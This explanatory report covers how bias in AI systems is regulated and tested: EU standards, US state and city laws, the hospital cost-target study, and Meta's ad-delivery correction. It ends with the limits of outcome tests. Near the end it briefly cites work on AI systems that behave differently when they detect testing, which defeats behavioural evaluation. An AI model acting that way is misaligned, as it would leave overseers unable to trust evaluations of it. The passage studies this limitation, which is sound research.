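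CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards organisations responsible, have given this work to a joint committee. The committee had already approved a technical report on data governance and a specification on treating unwanted bias in classification and regression, according to *Standardised bias?*, an article in the *Internet Policy Review*. It is now writing a draft standard, prEN 18283, for the AI Act itself. The project entry from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dates the start of work to November 2024 and lists a draft edition for November 2026.

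The draft covers bias from algorithmic factors, such as design choices, as well as bias from data. It also covers bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". If engineers look for departures from the specification, they may find a model that rates women lower than it should under that specification. They would be less likely to question a specification that is itself wrong, such as one that defines the task as predicting biased ratings. The scope includes no particular metric or pass mark.

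The standards are late. The draft on risk management had only recently gone to the Commission when the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported on progress in February 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had announced an exceptional shortcut for AI standards. If the public consultation on a draft goes well, they skip the formal vote, publish the standard, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use the shortcut for the bias standard, providers may get a first version with known objections unresolved.

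The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons are that standards and other guidance are not ready and that member states have been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. According to a recital, a type of system already on the market before the duties apply to it can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly. A vendor that starts selling a hiring model in November 2027 could therefore go on selling it to private employers for years without meeting Article 10.

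### American bills mostly regulate outputs

American legislators have focused more on outputs. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2025) surveyed 75 bills introduced between January 2022 and September 2024, 62 in the states and 13 in Congress. It found that 44 expressly aimed to reduce bias, and that about 82% of those 44 regulated outputs. Excluding bills that mainly set up commissions or working groups raises the share to 94%.

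The survey counts a bill as output-based if it would make someone test or audit a system for different effects on different groups. This includes general impact assessments, so a bill can count without containing an impact ratio. Only a few of the bills that would require a bias audit define what that audit is. The categories also overlap. Among the bias bills that did more than set up a commission, 67% would require some form of disclosure and 32% some human involvement. Many of the 75 bills never became law.

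A 2024 New Jersey bill is among the few that define the calculation. It would require employers to calculate an impact ratio by comparing favourable outcomes in a "protected class" with those in a "control class", but it does not define "control class". The 1978 Guidelines did specify the comparison group.

The bills also differed on what should happen after a bad result. Some only require the developer or user to publish it, or send it to an agency or the state's attorney general. At the other extreme, a 2022 bill in New Jersey would have forbidden banks, insurers and health-care providers to use "discriminatory" systems. According to the survey, the bill counted a system as discriminatory if it selected members of a protected class at a disproportionate rate compared with other people. Under such a rule, a gap in selection rates is enough to establish a violation, and there is no justification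 stage.

Only two of the 75 bills restricted the data a system may use. One of them, in Illinois, would have barred employers from using AI to consider race when rejecting applicants. The legislature replaced that restriction with a rule about outputs before passing the bill, which became law in August 2024. The change made sense because a model without access to race can often infer it from other data.

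The *Harvard Law Review* concludes from the pattern that legislators find existing law inadequate and want it to correct unequal outcomes from people as well as machines. The survey itself suggests a simpler explanation. Nobody knows whether the intent that counts would be that of the people whose past decisions trained the system, its developers, or the employer who uses it. Outputs are much easier to observe than intent, so legislators who wanted a duty that someone could check could choose outputs without any theory of equality.

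### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is the clearest example of an outcome test written into law. Under the law, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates before using the tool.

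The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the rules for the calculation. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio of each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

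Many tools produce a score and leave the selection to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of everyone in the sample and calculates the share of each group above it. Suppose that a tool scores 500 men and 500 women, and that 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The rates are 52% and 48%, so the impact ratio is about 0.92. If the employer then interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores, 75 men and 25 women, the rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33. The rules require the employer to publish the ratio of 0.92.

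New York City did not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold for Local Law 144, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The penalties, from $500 to $1,500 per violation, are for using a tool without an audit or without notifying candidates. A rejected applicant may still sue under ordinary discrimination law, and a low published ratio would help them start a case.

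The auditor does not have to find out what the tool predicts or whether the prediction is related to the job. The closest requirement is that the employer's notice to candidates must name the job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An employer could write "reliability" in that notice when the model actually ranks people by signs that they belonged to a sports club, and the audit would not reveal the mistake.

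Few employers have published audits. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest may not have broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision, and outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring its duty. An employer whose ratio would look bad has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

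The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These findings are evidence of weak enforcement and a loose definition of who is covered. They provide little evidence about whether published impact ratios are useful.

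### Colorado's duty of care and its replacement

Colorado tried a broader approach in Senate Bill 24-205 (2024), which required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact on the basis of a protected characteristic. The word "unlawful" allowed the defences in existing law, so a gap in selection rates would have been a reason to investigate but not a violation by itself.

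Companies that used high-risk systems had to run a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments. Each assessment had to state the system's purpose, analyse the risk of algorithmic discrimination, and describe the data and performance metrics. A company that discovered discrimination had to report it to the state's attorney general. Following NIST's voluntary framework counted towards a defence, which gave the framework some legal force. On paper, the law covered purpose, data, process and effects together, more than any other American law of the time, but it did not say how to measure a discriminatory effect.

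Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but publicly objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas he said discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct. This is wrong about employment law, where claimants have been able to win without proving intent since *Griggs*. But the objection has had some success elsewhere, and Texas adopted an intent standard in its own AI law in 2025.

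The legislature postponed the start of Colorado's law from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop it (*xAI v. Weiser*). *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the company particularly challenged the provisions on algorithmic discrimination. xAI claimed that parts of the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The federal Justice Department moved to join the case.

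The equal protection claim raises a problem for any American law that makes developers correct unequal outputs. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court held that New Haven had intentionally discriminated when it threw out a fire department's exam results because too few Black and Hispanic candidates had passed. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* reads the judgment narrowly, arguing that developers may still take race into account while designing and testing a system, before anyone relies on the results. Courts have not settled whether that is right. If it is wrong, a developer who adjusts a model to improve its impact ratio by race could be breaking the law.

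Colorado's legislature passed a replacement bill before the courts could decide. The bill was introduced on 1 May 2026, and within nine days the Senate had passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). According to EPIC, the replacement removed the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC also thought the changes might make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

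The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about intended uses, types of training data and known limitations. If a system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can correct inaccurate personal data, but not a prediction or a score, and can ask for human review where that is "commercially reasonable".

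In Colorado, no one has to calculate anything about groups, but the human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output and must not simply defer to it. The reviewer should therefore learn more about the basis of a single decision than an auditor in New York has to learn about a whole system. But a reviewer who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice a disparity between groups.

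Colorado's new law leaves discrimination itself to existing law. A rejected applicant can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination statute, and compliance with the new law is no defence. A court divides fault between developer and user. The applicant loses the impact assessment that the company would otherwise have had to write. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to notify and explain, and the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post for this work in the first year.

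### How the statistics came in

| Instrument | What someone has to examine | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines and list (2019–2020) | Data, design and purpose, plus a fairness metric of the developer's choice | Nothing, as they are voluntary |
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | Nothing specific | Nothing for a developer |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Applications and outcomes, and whether the method suits a legitimate aim | Nothing for a developer |
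| NIST framework (2023) | Purpose and context, then bias by metrics of the organisation's choice | Nothing, as it is voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Data and the assumptions behind them, with a record of the training target and discriminatory impacts | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and possible withdrawal from the market, once the duties apply |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (2021) | Outputs, as impact ratios by sex and race | Nothing for a bad ratio, and a fine for having no audit |
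| Colorado's 2024 law | Purpose, data, process and the risk of unlawful effects | Action by the attorney general for lack of reasonable care, until the legislature replaced the law |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Single decisions, at the person's request | Action by the attorney general for missing notices or reviews, and ordinary discrimination claims |

The international principles are too general to be outcome tests, and several mention purpose. The EU's binding rule starts from data. Of the instruments in the table, only Local Law 144 requires a particular statistic, and New York attached no consequence to the result. The claim that AI principles replaced a question about reasons with a statistic is therefore too simple. It is more accurate for American bills, and more accurate still for what developers do when told to measure fairness but not how.

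By the time the OECD and the EU's experts published their principles, developers already had software for measuring fairness. In 2018, IBM released AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with more than 70 fairness metrics, and researchers at the University of Chicago released Aequitas, an audit tool whose default settings use the 0.8 threshold. Almost all the metrics in these toolkits can be calculated from a table of decisions, outcomes and group membership, so a developer could answer the expert group's question about metrics in an afternoon. No such software existed for the question about purpose, and answering it carefully might have meant asking a client whether it was predicting the right thing.

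Companies that sold hiring tools had also begun to use the four-fifths rule to vouch for their own products. In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson and colleagues (2021) audited pymetrics, which screened job candidates with games. They confirmed the company's claim that its process for building models met the four-fifths rule, but did not set out to test whether the games predicted success at work. New York's rules came two years later and use much the same calculation.

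Law enforcement has also used the statistical form as a remedy. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in how Facebook delivered housing advertisements. Meta agreed to stop offering one targeting tool and to build a second algorithm, called the Variance Reduction System. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* describes this system as rebalancing the results of the first algorithm. The parties then agreed that, by the end of 2023, the audience that saw a housing advertisement had to be within 10% of the eligible audience for about 92% of advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. Meta could meet those targets while the original algorithm continued to predict which users were likely to respond to an advertisement.

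## Can an outcome test reveal or correct a wrong objective?

Meta's settlement changed who saw housing advertisements but not what the ranking algorithm predicted. In an earlier investigation of software that American hospitals used to allocate extra care, however, an outcome test led researchers to a badly chosen training target. The manufacturer began working with them to replace it. The researchers found the problem largely because they could compare the software's outputs with something other than that target.

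### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals and insurers run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products.

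The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a yearly risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

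A standard audit would probably have found nothing wrong for Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients automatically identified, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. Under the four-fifths rule, only white patients would have appeared disadvantaged. The scores were also well calibrated to the training target, each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, those costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

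Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The explanation was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, mistrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. If a hospital spends less on one group at the same level of illness, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate that group's illness.

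To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are percentages of the selected group, not of all Black patients.

### What a different target changed

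The researchers next trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the training target. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. The researchers then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Training target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
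|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A developer could have defended any of these targets, and each model predicted all the outcomes reasonably well. But the share of Black patients in the top group was almost twice as high with one target as with another.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data for about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers suggested keeping the same data and training process but replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health. The change reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

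Human review had done much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation where the hospital picked at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. The doctors saw each patient's records, but the software's score still largely determined who enrolled.

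### Why the test found the target

Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by running an ordinary calibration test with a different outcome. The software roughly passes when the outcome is the next year's cost, but fails when it is the number of chronic illnesses. An auditor who has only the developer's data usually has to use the developer's outcome, and so cannot find out whether it was a good choice. Obermeyer and colleagues could check this because they had medical records as well as insurance claims.

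The researchers also knew that the software was trained to predict cost. The medical records alone would have shown that the scores understated Black patients' illness, but not why, since faulty data or a poorly fitted model could have produced a similar gap. Because they knew the target, the researchers could check that the model predicted cost well and conclude that the choice of target caused the gap.

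The number of chronic illnesses is itself an imperfect measure of need. Doctors can diagnose only the patients they see, so the count may miss illness in people who have trouble getting care. Such an undercount would probably make the true gap here larger than the measured one. The laboratory results are further evidence that the gap is real.

A more serious objection is that cost is a bad target only if the programme aimed to help the sickest patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the aim, which made predicting cost reasonable. But they say that care management programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and increase some other costs, such as primary care. An insurer that wanted savings would therefore have had good reason to predict avoidable costs, and doing so also put more Black patients in the top group. Even so, someone has to decide what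 a programme is for before anyone can judge whether its training target is wrong.

This case is also strong evidence only about training targets. The developers had documented cost as the model's training target, and the model did predict cost. If they had trained it to predict illness and it had learned to track something else, the same medical records might have revealed the mismatch, but no document would have explained it.

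Obermeyer and colleagues were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a better predictor, which they hoped would go into a future version of the software. Progress elsewhere seems to have been slow. According to the 2024 paper *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, there was still no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed health models for bias. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* that researchers had mostly adjusted models, optimisation methods and thresholds, with few substantial efforts to correct the data. A training target is part of the data, so if they are right, repairs like the one in 2019 are still uncommon.

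### How Facebook chooses who sees an advertisement

In *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government challenged Meta's ranking algorithm, but the remedy mostly acted on the algorithm's results. According to the Justice Department's case page, the government filed its complaint on 21 June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, the main federal law against housing discrimination. The court approved a settlement six days later, so the allegations never went to trial. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act at the time.

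An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, but Meta decides which members of that audience see the advertisement. Each time a user could see one, the advertisements aimed at that user compete in an automated auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

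The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually sets the bid too, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a landlord's advertisement has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.05, in arbitrary units. Meta predicts a 2% chance that Anna will click and a 1% chance that Ben will. The advertisement is worth 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for Anna and 0.15 for Ben. If a rival advertisement is worth 0.20 for each of them, Anna sees the landlord's advertisement and Ben does not. If Meta's model makes similar predictions about many other men and women, most of the audience will be female, even though the landlord never asked to reach women rather than men.

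The same process can separate users by race. The Justice Department alleged that Meta's delivery system used information related to users' race and sex to predict which advertisements were relevant to them. As a result, it said, the people who saw housing advertisements differed by race and sex from the people the advertisers had targeted. Earlier researchers had run pairs of advertisements that separated the platform's choices from the advertiser's, and found skewed delivery even when advertisers chose a neutral audience.

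### Correcting the audience

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares two audiences. The eligible audience consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. The actual audience consists of the eligible users who saw the particular advertisement. Meta counts impressions, meaning the number of times an advertisement appears on a screen. For each group it calculates a share of the impressions that the eligible audience received from all advertisers (the eligible ratio), and a share of the impressions of this advertisement (the delivery ratio). The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

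variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the actual split to match the eligible one, not variance in the usual statistical sense. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but men get 40% of the actual impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so a tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men. Meta makes the same calculation for race with four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. It estimates each user's race from their surname and postcode.

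If the two ratios differ, the system changes the bid. Suppose the landlord's advertisement has reached too few men, and the system multiplies the bid for Ben by 1.6. The advertisement is now worth 16 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.21 for him, which beats the rival's 0.20, so he sees it. Meta still predicts that he is half as likely as Anna to click. The system does not receive Ben's sex or race. A separate model uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will bring the audience closer to the target.

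The bid adjustment does not change how Meta predicts relevance, which is what the government had objected to. It does arguably change the objective of the delivery system as a whole, which now maximises the value of advertisements while limiting demographic differences. The settlement also removed some inputs to delivery. Meta gave up a targeting tool that found users who resembled other users, and agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics.

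### The results

The agreement set minimum percentages of housing advertisements that had to stay within a variance of 5% or 10%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found that Meta exceeded all of these minimums for May to August 2024.

| Variance limit | Ads with at least 300 impressions: required / achieved | Ads with more than 1,000 impressions: required / achieved |
|---|---|---|
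| Sex, 10% | 90.2% / 93.7% | 91.7% / 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% / 86.3% | 84.5% / 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% / 83.8% | 81.0% / 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% / 64.0% | 61.0% / 68.8% |

The reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the Justice Department's consent to the choice. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but they started from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement, so the match is good evidence that Meta did the arithmetic correctly and weaker evidence that the totals were right. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on synthetic data and found that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning a user to a racial group. It considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

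Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, as ordinary advertisers. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, each for 24 hours with a budget of $20, and labelled one of each pair as a housing advertisement to turn the system on. The advertisements were actually for other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses, and the researchers chose several because they expected a skewed audience. In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the variance was always above 10% without the system. With it, the variance was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex changed less, because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs.

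These results are slightly less independent than they look. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the audiences of the advertisements with the system on. Those advertisements were likely to look good when measured against their own average. The experiment shows that the system gives very different advertisements similar audiences, but not that this is the audience Meta was supposed to match.

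It also shows that the ranking still produced skewed audiences when the system was off, well after the settlement. Without the system, Black users received 60–65% of the impressions of the hair advertisement, compared with 43–44% when the researchers labelled it as a housing advertisement. The system had a much weaker effect on job and credit advertisements, to which Meta had extended it voluntarily and without agreed targets. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as a job or credit advertisement, Black users received 55–60% of the impressions.

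Equal shares sometimes meant that fewer people saw an advertisement. With the system on, the advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. In four of six experiments with the hair advertisement, both of the groups compared saw it less. The settlement permitted these smaller audiences because it counted impressions and did not require the total to stay the same. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by sex.

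The agreement also gave equal weight to small and large advertisements. It allowed exceptions for race on 19% of advertisements, and Meta could have used them all on its largest ones. In a sample of political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Nothing suggests that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's compliance figures would not have ruled it out.

### After the court's oversight

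The government's main leverage was the lawsuit. When the Justice Department announced the settlement in 2022, it said it would go back to court if Meta's changes did not adequately address the disparities. The court's oversight was due to run until 27 June 2026. The Justice Department's *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement* dates from January 2025, and no extension or plans by Meta for the system appear to have been publicly announced, so it is unclear whether housing advertisements still get the same correction. The experiments suggest that skewed audiences would return if Meta switched the correction off, because the ranking that produced them is still there.

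On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish company had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The Institute's opinions are not legally binding. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights foundation, brought the case with the campaign group Global Witness, whose tests showed that Facebook distributed job advertisements along stereotypical lines. Facebook mainly showed women advertisements for "typically female professions", as Egypt Independent reported from CNN.

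Meta had told Global Witness that it did not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender, according to the group's *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*. That reply concerns advertisers' intent but does not answer a complaint about delivery, since an audience can be skewed even when advertisers do not target by gender. The Institute held that Meta should have monitored its algorithm and adjusted it to prevent the stereotyping. Meta might satisfy that duty by correcting audiences, as it did in the United States, or by changing what the algorithm predicts.

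### What each correction needed

Meta's test would have passed the biased hospital software. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the variance by race was about 6%, within the 10% limit. The simulated selection, in which 46.5% of the patients were Black, would have failed with a variance of about 35%. A system that adjusted scores to bring the software's variance down to zero would have taken places away from Black patients, who were already sicker than white patients with the same scores.

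Meta's test is easier to justify in housing than in medicine, which it was not designed for. Under the test, everyone in the eligible audience has an equal claim to see an advertisement, which is reasonable when an advertiser offers a flat to the public. A hospital's patients do not have equal claims on extra nurses, because some are much sicker than others. The test works when the right distribution of outputs is known in advance, which it was not in the hospital.

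To find the problem in the hospital software, the researchers needed a separate measure of illness and access to the training target. Fixing it also required a more suitable target and a manufacturer willing to use it. Meta's correction required estimates of users' race, an agreed reference audience, control over the auction, and a court that could enforce the settlement's targets. Nobody had to decide what "relevance" ought to mean, which made the settlement easier to reach and check but left the relevance prediction unexamined.

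A closer equivalent of the hospital test would check whether users who are equally interested in finding a home are equally likely to see housing advertisements. Past clicks are a poor measure of that interest, since people cannot click on advertisements they never see. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends that platforms ask users about their preferences for advertisements about economic opportunities and act on the answers instead of the platforms' own judgments of relevance. The answers would also give an auditor a measure of interest that does not come from the ranking algorithm. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit advertisements.

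## Why can systems with different objectives pass the same test?

Researchers could find the hospital software's badly chosen target because it had already affected the patients in their data. But a wrong objective can have no visible effect in the cases an auditor examines.

If two systems give the same output in every case an auditor tests, the auditor has the same data for both, so any metric calculated from that data will also be the same. This is true of the impact ratio, equalized odds and calibration, even if the systems would give different outputs in other cases.

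*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this for AI systems that may respond to signs of being tested. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour in every interaction that a test covers, but to different behaviour elsewhere, the test cannot show which of them a system has. The proof is short because it assumes that such a pair exists, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as conditional. Its practical importance depends on whether people build systems like this.

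*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method for deliberately training several models that perform about equally well on data like their training data but behave differently on other data. The more such models one can train, the less the data determine what a model learns. The paper also warns that good performance on unfamiliar data may be accidental, so passing one extra test under new conditions does not establish what a model has learned.

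### Two hiring systems

Suppose two companies sell systems that pick applicants for interview. In a test, both systems select the same people, who make up 30% of the men and 30% of the women. Nobody in the test has a long career gap. System A ignores gaps, while System B rejects everyone who has one. System B may have learned to require 60 months of work in the past five years, which every applicant in the test had.

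In real use, 30% of women and 2% of men have long gaps, and gaps are unrelated to the systems' other criteria. System A selects 300 of every 1,000 women and 300 of every 1,000 men, so its impact ratio is still 1. System B rejects everyone with a long gap and selects 30% of the rest, which is 210 of every 1,000 women (30% of 700) and 294 of every 1,000 men (30% of 980). Its selection rates are therefore 21% and 29.4%, and its impact ratio is 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold.

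Adding a few applicants with gaps to the test might not be enough to make System B fail. If 10% of the women and 2% of the men in the test had gaps, System B would select 27% of the women and 29.4% of the men, a ratio of 0.92. With the men's share still at 2%, the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if more than about 21.6% of the women had gaps.

An auditor who looked separately at applicants with career gaps would notice the problem much sooner. A system that ignored gaps would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of rejecting 20 such applicants in a row. But the auditor would have to think to check for career gaps, and New York's rules, for example, require comparisons only by sex and race.

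### What a clean record shows

A developer may reply that the system has made no mistakes in thousands of cases. Medical statisticians have a simple rule for such records. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*).

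The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each case fails independently with probability p. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, because a system with a higher rate would pass all 3,000 less than 5% of the time.

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, explains that the calculation requires independent cases with a constant probability of failure. The 0.1% limit therefore applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. Suppose a failure is an applicant whom System A would have selected but System B rejects because of a career gap. System B could process 3,000 applicants without gaps and have no failures. In real use, it would fail on 30% of the women with gaps, who are 30% of all women. That is a failure rate of 9% among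 women, or 90 times the limit.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyses conditions that are rare in testing but common in use. For example, a self-driving car's makers might test it mostly on clear roads and then sell it to someone in a snowy region. If a condition occurs in 0.1% of test cases, a tester needs 1,000 random cases on average to encounter it once, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance of encountering it.

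Srivastava also proves a lower limit on how wrong a tester's estimate of the risk in use must be, on average, in the worse of two possibilities: that the system is safe, or that it fails under the rare condition. After m random test cases, the limit is

average error ≥ (δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

where ε is the condition's frequency in the test, δ is its frequency in use, and L is how much the condition raises the failure rate. For women in the hiring example, δ and L are both 0.3 and ε is 0, so the average error is at least 2.25 percentage points however large the test is. The real position is worse than this minimum. The tester has no way to tell whether the failure rate for women will be 0% or 9%, and even a guess halfway between them is wrong by 4.5 points.

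Choosing test cases cleverly may not help. Srivastava constructs systems whose bad cases are so scattered that a tester cannot use earlier answers to find them. But this is a worst case, and a tester who knows the field can include familiar conditions such as career gaps and snow.

### The same statistics on different grounds

Even with unlimited data on the right applicants, an auditor may not be able to tell why a system favours some of them. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls a test "oblivious" if it uses only each person's group, the outcome, and the system's score or decision. The impact ratio, equalized odds and calibration are all oblivious. The paper gives two cases that no oblivious test can distinguish.

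Both cases can involve a lender that scores applicants by how likely they are to repay. Half the applicants belong to a group coded +1 and half to a group coded −1. In the first group 88% repay, compared with 12% in the second. These rates are extreme, but they allow the example to use simple formulas.

In the profiling case, the lender has a number summarising each applicant's financial record, a noisy sign of whether they will repay. It also has a feature that reveals their group, such as the languages they speak at home. Because one group repays more often, the most accurate score is the financial record plus a code for the applicant's group. Two applicants who differ only in group, each with a record of 0.5, get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to repayment probabilities of 95% and 27%.

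In the income case, repayment depends on income alone, and one group tends to earn more. The most accurate score is the applicant's income, on a suitable scale, so two people with the same income get the same score, whatever their group.

Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that group, score and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. Both scores are calibrated, and both fail equalized odds. An oblivious test depends only on that distribution, so it must give both scores the same result, although the lender seems to discriminate directly only in the profiling case.

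Correcting the scores does not resolve this. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender subtracts the group code from the score. In the profiling case, this leaves only the financial record, so the lender stops using group membership. In the income case, the lender starts using group membership, because the same subtraction takes a point from everyone in one group and gives a point to everyone in the other.

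Giving the auditor the input data does not help much unless the auditor also knows what the inputs mean and which of them affect repayment. Later researchers proposed criteria that use this causal information. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that one of them, unresolved discrimination, can distinguish the two cases because it depends on causes as well as the joint distribution. But these criteria require causal assumptions, which people may dispute. Hardt and colleagues themselves advise against treating a pass as proof of fairness or a failure as proof of unfairness.

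The result concerns what a decision is based on, not its objective. In both cases the lender's objective is to predict repayment as accurately as possible.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system's objective is to obtain as much of a numerical reward as possible, which it learns to do by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from observed behaviour to the reward that would explain it. This is difficult because, as Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than another.

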